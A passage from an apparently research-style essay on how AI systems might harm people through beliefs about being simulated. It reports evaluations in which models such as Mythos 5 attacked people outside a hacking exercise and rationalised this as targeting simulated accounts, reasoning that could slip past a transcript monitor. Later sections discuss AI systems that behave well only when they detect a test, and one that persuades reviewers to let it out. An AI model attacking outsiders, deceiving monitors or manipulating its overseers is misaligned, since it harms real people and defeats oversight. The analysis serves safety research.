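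All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to have caused this. Opus 5, which the researchers used as a judge, found that what Mythos 5 saw during the attack counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and for a link in only one.

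Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. If they are right, the incident differs from anthropic capture. A captured AI starts with a belief about simulation and acts on it, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have started with a plan and then found a belief that excused it. Correcting the belief would not be enough to stop such a model. But the evidence for this comes largely from the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, neither of which reliably shows what caused their behaviour.

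In some other cases, models had better reason to believe that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests built by one partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. These incidents fit the carelessness explanation better, because the false belief came from the testers. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning there had the same bias towards calling its targets simulated.

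Such reasoning also makes harmful behaviour harder to catch. Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clearly stated target. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to look for another way in. AISI ran each challenge two to five times per model and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

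| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful | Under 10% |
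| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The low figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are less reassuring than they look, since when those models did not attack, it was mostly because they expected the attack to fail. Opus 4.8 also reached the limit on its reasoning length in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have attacked more often if the runs had been longer.

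Among the OpenAI models, belief in a simulation and attacks rose together. GPT-5.5 rarely said that its tool results were fake and never attacked, while GPT-6 Astra nearly always said so and attacked in about a third of its runs. This pattern fits carelessness, but the later models were also more capable, which could by itself explain the attacks. GPT-6 Astra was also right that its surroundings were fake, so its attacks don't show what it would do to people it thought were real. Carelessness can't explain the difference between companies, because Mythos 5 attacked nearly twice as often as GPT-6 Astra but seldom said that its tool results were fake.

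Among the Anthropic models, suspicion of a test tended to accompany caution. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct (an alignment test) in only 2% of runs, though it identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often and hardly ever attacked. In the replays of the July incident, Opus 5.5 never attacked, and its reasoning contained more suspicion of an alignment test.

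The newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test, or because Anthropic had trained them better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Comparing the models can't settle the question because they differ in training as well as in how strongly they suspect a test. A better experiment would vary only how strongly a single model suspects an alignment test and see whether its behaviour changed.

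UK AISI has also tested whether Anthropic's models would continue acts of sabotage. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, actively did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned that these results should be interpreted cautiously, partly because models are increasingly aware of tests.

Telling a simulation from reality can be hard even for a model that tries. In one passage from the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 wrongly argued that a valid security certificate proved it was connected to a real website. In another, it correctly decided that the certificate was part of the simulation. Models also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of the internal use it examined. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

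### Testers are not cosmic simulators

These results are most relevant to the worry that an AI will discount people as unreal. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated while attacking them, and it had poor evidence for this. But it thought only that a few accounts belonged to the exercise, not that the whole universe was simulated. It was also trying to capture a flag rather than earn a reward from outside the world.

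We can infer much less from the results about how an AI would treat simulators. A model has good grounds to suspect a test, because testers exist and test models often. It also has a good idea of what the testers want, because its developers trained it on their judgements of good and bad answers. If the newer Anthropic models behaved well because they thought someone was judging them, they must have known that the judges disapproved of attacking strangers. Developers can also see from a model's behaviour that it misjudged their wishes, and retrain it.

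No such training exists for the wishes of cosmic simulators. An AI that had learned to please whoever might be watching would have to guess what the simulators wanted, and nobody could tell it whether it had guessed right.

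## Whether better values would help

An AI with good values could still sacrifice people because of what it believes or how it makes decisions. Chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) separates values, beliefs and decision-making in a list of four design choices that anyone building a superintelligence should be able to explain and justify. Goal content is what the AI pursues. Decision theory is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as causal or evidential decision theory. Epistemology covers its prior and its other assumptions about the world, including its theory of anthropics, such as SSA or SIA. Ratification is whether people review the AI's plans before it acts on them.

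*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) similarly puts world-models and decision theory under one heading and value specification under another.

Bostrom worries about an AI that reasons well enough in most situations to be dangerous but has one flaw in an area that matters, like a quick-witted person who gives everything for a false dogma. For example, if an AI assigns zero prior probability to an infinite universe, it will reject the idea whatever astronomers find. A flawed decision theory could be worse. It might determine whether the AI gives in to extortion by hypothetical civilisations, and Bostrom thinks the result could be an existential catastrophe.

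### Five kinds of values

People could come to harm in four ways. Simulators might promise the AI something it values, the AI might discount people as unreal, its predictions might reflect what simulators would show it, or it might be mistaken about which observer it is. The table compares how well five kinds of values protect against each. Bostrom compares only satiable and linear goals, so the rest of the table is a reconstruction.

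| What the AI values | Promised benefits | People discounted as unreal | Distorted predictions | Miscounted observers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own reward or survival | Resists unlikely offers while humans control its reward | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Satiable goals | Resists unlikely offers, but not likely threats | No protection | No protection | Can limit the stakes |
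| Everyone's welfare, linearly | Most exposed | Some protection | No protection | Can raise the stakes |
| The people now living | Resists rewards that go to strangers | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Firm rules against harming people | Blocks harm the AI does itself | Works if the rule covers apparent people | No protection | Blocks harm the AI does itself |

**Its own reward or survival.** A selfish AI can be harder to tempt than a benevolent one. Bostrom's AI that wants reward tokens would lose about 1% of everything it could want by defying its operators, because defiance adds at least one percentage point to the risk of losing the next token. Suppose this AI is 90% confident that it is in a simulation, and that simulators could give it everything for harming people and nothing for refusing. It would still refuse unless they were at least 1.1 percentage points more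 likely to reward harm than to reward restraint. In the earlier calculation, a benevolent AI with linear concern for welfare sacrificed everyone alive for a net chance of about one in ten billion, which is more than a hundred million times smaller.

The selfish AI holds out only because its operators control its reward. It does not care about the people themselves, so if it seized the tokens, even the slightest net chance of a further reward could lead it to harm them. A belief in simulation could not make it care less about people, because it does not care about them to begin with. If it accepted the doomsday argument, it might attack anyone it saw as a rival for survival.

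Bostrom argued that satiable goals make an AI easier to capture, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) agrees. It compares belief in a simulation to belief in an off-switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing. But a limit on how much the AI values rewards also makes it less likely to act against people in exchange for a very large one. Both points can hold because the limit restricts what the AI can gain, but not what it can lose.

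Suppose an AI cares about 8 billion people, and their present lives already give it 99% of what it wants. Its goals are satiable, so it has little use for $10^{20}$ extra lives. But if it is 90% sure that it is simulated, and thinks there is a net 1% chance that simulators will end its world unless it obeys, it would sacrifice up to 72 million people to protect the rest. If the net chance were one in a million, it would still sacrifice up to 7,200. Satiable goals are therefore a good defence against improbable offers of enormous rewards, but they offer little protection when simulators seem likely to exist and their wishes seem clear.

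An AI that values everyone's welfare linearly has some protection against discounting people as unreal. If simulators offer nothing outside the simulation, it will act mostly as if its world is real, because it could do far more good in a real world than in a simulated one. It will also give simulated people full weight if it thinks they are conscious. But it has no particular attachment to the people around it.

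Bostrom gives an example that involves no simulators. Suppose the correct moral theory requires as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. An AI that did only what morality permitted might convert everything it could reach into matter arranged to produce pleasure, killing everyone. Bostrom would rather set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for maximising pleasure. An AI that valued pleasure strictly in proportion to its amount would reject even this compromise, because using one galaxy less efficiently would reduce the total. Such an AI would also have good reason to give up the people it serves if it were promised slightly more happiness elsewhere.

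The same values can make mistakes about observers more harmful. In the coin case, an AI that adds up everyone's gains accepts longer odds than one that averages them. Different values can change which bets an AI accepts, but they don't help it work out how many observers there are.

Bostrom distinguishes an impersonal perspective, which counts everyone equally and welcomes new happy lives, from a person-affecting one, which focuses on people who exist or will exist anyway. An AI that cared only about people now living would reject a reward of $10^{20}$ new lives for strangers.

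Simulators could respond by offering the reward to the same people. Suppose everyone alive has 40 years left. Simulators want the AI to sacrifice a billion people, and they offer the remaining 7 billion a million years of life each in the outside world. At a net chance of one in a million, an AI that is 90% sure it is simulated expects to gain 6.3 billion years of life and lose 40 billion, so it refuses. But it would accept at any net chance above about one in 160,000, and simulators could lower that threshold by offering longer lives.

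Special concern for the living is also the value most easily weakened by doubts about whether people are real. If the people around the AI are not conscious, it may have nobody to care about. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people who think they are in a simulation may have reason to care less about others, a point that *A testable framework for AI alignment* repeats. Even an AI that deeply loved its makers could reach the same conclusion with regret and still act on it.

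**Firm rules.** No promised benefit can justify breaking a firm rule against harming people, but the wording of the rule matters. Under Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The part about inaction would again give simulators a way to influence the AI, because it might have to sacrifice a few people to stop them from harming everyone. A rule that covers only the AI's own actions avoids this but permits a good deal of neglect. The AI could forbid lifesaving research or stop maintaining a city's flood defences without injuring anyone itself.

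Bostrom also asks how a robot following Asimov's law should weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. Nearly every useful action, including vaccination, carries some risk, so a workable rule needs a threshold for how much risk counts as harm. The AI would estimate that risk from its own beliefs. If a mistake about observers made it almost certain that a treatment was safe, it could kill people while sincerely following the rule.

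### Why good values don't correct a forecast

Suppose an aligned AI has to choose between two vaccines. The ordinary evidence shows that vaccine A would save 900,000 people and vaccine B would save 100,000. But the AI is 99% sure that it is in a simulation whose makers want people to choose B and will reverse the two results. It therefore expects A to save 108,000 people and B to save 892,000. It chooses B, and if its world is real, 800,000 more people die than if it had chosen A.

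Caring more about people doesn't help. If the AI gives each life twice as much weight, both totals double and B still looks better. An AI that wanted only a reward for each life saved would make the same choice. A rule against harming people wouldn't stop the AI from choosing B either, since both vaccines save lives.

An AI that cares only about what happens in base reality is an exception. It would ignore the results it expects in a simulation and choose A. But simulators could still tempt it with rewards in base reality, and its stated forecasts might be no better. If officials asked it which vaccine would save more people, it might honestly answer B, and they would act on that answer as the humans acted on the oracle's.

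*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes how an AI could come to make such predictions without being given a goal. If the AI is very uncertain about how its cameras work, it may consider whether its data comes from simulated cameras. To correct this, developers have to change what the AI has learned about the source of its data, and training it to be kind doesn't do that.

### Does sharing our values include reasoning well?

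An AI that truly shared our values would care whether its beliefs were true, because false ones could lead it to harm the people it wanted to help. It would know that we distrust long chains of speculative argument, and that most of us would want a say before it did anything irreversible on our behalf. It would presumably treat simulated people decently, as we would want to be treated in their place. On this view, an AI that would sacrifice a city to please imaginary simulators is not well aligned.

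Such an AI might follow Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, doing what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. As Bostrom explains it, the AI should act only on wishes that it can predict with fairly high confidence and that people broadly share. It should need more agreement to steer the world towards one narrow idea of the good than to prevent a particular outcome. A great sacrifice for unseen beings would probably fail these tests. Bostrom adds that the AI would avoid running simulations full of suffering if it thought humanity would condemn them.

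Bostrom applies a similar idea to how the AI reasons. It could look for the decision theory we would want it to use if we had thought about the question for long enough. But it needs another theory to guide the search, and that theory could lead it to make an irreversible mistake, such as permanently rewriting itself to follow a bad one. Bostrom is more hopeful about the AI's beliefs, because enough evidence tends to remove moderate differences between priors. That hope is weakest for beliefs about simulators who have never revealed themselves, since the AI may have no evidence that could correct its prior.

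People also disagree about how much of this work an AI could do for us. According to *Superintelligence 25*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Christiano argued that developers don't need to settle decision theory before creating human-level AI, while Soares and Fallenstein focused on problems they thought people couldn't safely delegate. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, raises the question of whether AIs' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect such a lag is that we can check a proof by computer and a forecast against events, but we have no comparable test for whether SSA or SIA is right. An AI could do extremely well on everything its developers can check and still adopt a theory of anthropics that they would reject.

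It is also unclear which way of reasoning we would endorse. Carlsmith prefers SIA, Bostrom rejects it, and Armstrong tries to avoid the choice. An AI that sincerely wanted to reason in a way humans would endorse could study all three positions and still have to guess which way that is.

Consulting people would add little protection if they believed the AI when it told them that they were probably simulated. Under Bostrom's "principle of epistemic deference", we should usually defer to a superintelligence's opinions because they are more likely than ours to be true. But in a note in the book, he makes a possible exception for indexical information, meaning information about who, where or when one is. In those cases, the superintelligence might have to explain what it would be rational to believe from *our* perspective. The farmer in Matolcsi's story needed such an explanation, since he had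 evidence of his own consciousness that the AI lacked.

If "good values" include the right prior, theory of anthropics and decision theory, then an AI with good values is safe from most of these mistakes by definition. The claim that good values would help is then trivial, because an AI that wants the right things and reasons correctly will usually do the right thing. It gives developers no reason to think that training an AI to be kind and honest will also teach it to reason correctly about anthropics.

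A more modest version of the claim, that ordinary values can limit the damage from a false belief, isn't trivial. Developers can train an AI to want people's consent, to admit when it is unsure and to prefer actions that people can undo, without settling any question about simulations. A commenter on *Superintelligence 25* makes the related point that some very good people have acted morally because of a confused or mistaken picture of the world. However, a false belief that a neighbour feels nothing could very easily affect how someone treats that neighbour, while a false belief about the origin of the stars need not.

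### Keeping the AI from thinking about simulators

The most direct safeguard is to stop the AI from considering whether it is being simulated. In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky recommends that the first advanced AI not think about aliens who might have built superintelligences or be running simulations. He is also concerned about dangers other than capture. An AI that imagined a hostile superintelligence in enough detail might in effect be running one, which could then escape. It might harm conscious beings that it created while modelling an alien civilisation. It could also give in to blackmail by an imagined paperclip maximiser, which would threaten something terrible unless the AI secretly changed its own goal to making paperclips.

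Yudkowsky knows of no task that requires an AI to think about such beings, unless the AI is what he calls a Sovereign, one that acts on its own in the world at large. The advice therefore suits an AI that designs medicines better than one that governs a planet. Following it would also limit what we could learn from an AI. A capable AI would naturally consider alien civilisations if asked why we see no sign of them in space, and developers would have to keep it from pursuing that question even when the answer seemed useful.

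Christiano replied on Arbital that if humans can imagine these scenarios, it is "pretty futile" to try to keep sophisticated AIs from considering them. He was more optimistic about addressing the problem through how the AI learns. A commenter on *Modeling distant superintelligences* argued that an AI with so much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, and that developers would then need to ensure it could judge its own weaknesses accurately, which they have to do anyway. A reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, defended the precaution for an AI that is very powerful but designed to use only a fraction of its abilities. If such an AI contained a smaller, hostile mind without those limits, restricting the AI itself might not be enough.

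Christiano's objection seems right for an AI that reads what people write, since the simulation argument is widely known. But developers could still discourage the AI from acting on the idea. Yudkowsky suggests alarms that go off when the AI starts to imagine distant superintelligences planning to manipulate it. He also warns against designs in which the AI's beliefs about its environment could cause a catastrophe on their own. He recommends adding a check that relies on something the AI senses directly, such as a switch that people can press. Even if the AI became convinced that simulators were its true programmers, it would still notice the switch.

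*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a less deliberate form of this safeguard. A model doesn't need the simulation hypothesis to do well in training, so it may never devote capacity to the idea. Developers would have no guarantee of this, and the model could still take up the idea later when somebody asks about it.

Bostrom suggests a temporary version, which he calls restricted rationality. The AI would start with a simple decision theory that ignored esoteric considerations, including some that might be legitimate, and would switch to a more sophisticated theory once it met certain conditions. Bostrom calls it an open question whether this could work. Someone would also have to choose the conditions, and an AI that was safe because it ignored simulators might become unsafe once it was allowed to consider them.

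Preventing an AI from thinking about simulators would also remove the possible benefits of such thoughts. Nelson's promise and Matolcsi's offer couldn't restrain a badly aligned AI that never considered simulators. Developers also couldn't try the "Hail Mary", which Bostrom calls half-baked. In this approach, an AI works out what superintelligences elsewhere would ask it to do and follows those imagined instructions. Bostrom notes that it couldn't work if every civilisation relied on it, because some civilisation has to solve the problem without it.

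### Limiting rewards and ignoring tiny probabilities

Developers could limit how much the AI values any outcome, or have it treat very small probabilities as zero. Either would stop an offer of $10^{20}$ lives with a one-in-a-million probability from outweighing everyone alive, if the limit was low enough or the cut-off high enough.

An AI with a cap on value stops caring about further good once it reaches the cap. Bostrom thinks some waste is acceptable because the universe's resources are so vast. *Superintelligence 25* points out that this depends on our values. Even if each person has less and less use for extra resources, someone who wants as many happy people as possible could use the rest to create more of them. For that person, a cap low enough to protect people today might give up most of the future's potential value.

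Ignoring small probabilities can also have bad results in ordinary decisions. Suppose a water treatment chemical has a one in two million chance of killing each person who drinks the water, and 8 billion people drink it. About 4,000 of them will die. An AI that ignores any chance below one in a million could approve the chemical if it considered each person separately. If it asked whether *anyone* would die, the probability would be close to 100%, and it couldn't ignore the deaths. The rule therefore has to specify both the cut-off and how the AI divides up the possibilities.

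There is a reasonable argument for ignoring probabilities below some cut-off. If an AI thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that a long argument contains a serious mistake, it shouldn't put much trust in a probability of one in a million that the argument produced. But a cut-off wouldn't help with an AI that has persuaded itself that simulators are 20% likely to want a sacrifice, or with the vaccine forecast, where the AI was 99% confident.

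Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* suggests a remedy similar to Armstrong's for mistakes about observers. It concludes that people should regard themselves as the whole collection of their copies, which largely removes the need to update on being a particular observer. This approach has the same weakness as Armstrong's theory, because an AI that added up everyone's welfare could still take an enormous risk with the Earth.

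### Refusing threats

An AI could also adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. Bostrom notes that an agent designed to refuse blackmail may deter extortionists. The AI has to adopt the policy before it receives a threat that it considers credible.

How well this works depends on what it costs to make a threat. If a simulator gains $g$ when the AI gives in, spends $k$ on the simulation, and thinks the AI will give in with probability $p$, the threat is worth making when

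$$p\,g > k$$

Simulating a young AI may take very few resources. Suppose they are worth a billionth of what the simulator would gain if the AI gave in. The prospect of refusal would then deter the simulator only if it thought the AI had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of giving in.

The policy also requires the AI to recognise a threat. Matolcsi objects on moral grounds to deliberately bringing about what another agent most dislikes, even if the agent isn't conscious, which gives a fairly clear idea of what a threat is. But a simulator that shuts down a world for using too much computing power may not be threatening anyone. If the AI treated every such danger as blackmail, it could ignore a real danger and get everyone in its world killed. If it treated only deliberate punishment as a threat, simulators could still ask for the same sacrifice by offering a reward.

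The people harmed by a refusal may also be different from the people who benefit. If a simulator carries out its threat, the people in that simulation suffer so that others elsewhere are safer from blackmail. An AI that cares about the people in front of it might find this very hard to accept.

### Asking people first

Requiring human consent for drastic actions seems the most useful of these safeguards, because it doesn't depend on finding the correct theory of anthropics. In Bostrom's version, an oracle AI predicts what would happen if people launched a second, more powerful AI, and gives reviewers statistics, pictures and biographies of people who might live in that future. The reviewers could reject the plan, but only a few times before the project ended, so that they couldn't adjust every detail to suit themselves.

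Bostrom worries that a preview might reopen conflicts between groups that had agreed to let the AI decide, or spoil some of the future's surprises. *Superintelligence 25* argues that these drawbacks are tiny compared with the danger of destroying the world. It raises a bigger concern, which is that review may not be feasible. People could check a single AI before it gained power, but they couldn't closely supervise trillions of smarter, faster AIs.

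The guide also points out that an AI that has failed to learn the finer details of our values can't tell which parts of its plan we would dislike. This is less of a problem for an aligned AI with strange beliefs. It knows people would object to surrendering territory or losing a city, and it could tell them plainly that its reason for wanting this involves simulators. People could then refuse without having to understand SSA.

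A rule about consent, like a rule against harm, must cover anyone who appears to be a person. The reviewers also need forecasts that don't come from an AI with the same mistaken beliefs. Otherwise, the preview will show the sacrifice turning out well. For example, officials choosing a vaccine could ask for the trial data and a forecast that assumes the world is real.

A superintelligence might talk people into agreeing. Bostrom describes an informal experiment in which one person played an AI confined to a computer and had two hours to persuade another person, by text alone, to let it out. The person playing the AI succeeded in three of five attempts, and a superintelligence could presumably do better. Rules about what the AI may say to reviewers would help, as would a delay before any decision took effect, but in an emergency people would die during the delay. If a strict quarantine would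 save 10,000 people a day, discussing it for a week before starting would lead to 70,000 preventable deaths.

People can also be wrong about what they consent to. If the AI convinced a majority that simulators wanted a sacrifice, the majority might vote for it, and having been consulted would not help the people they chose to sacrifice.
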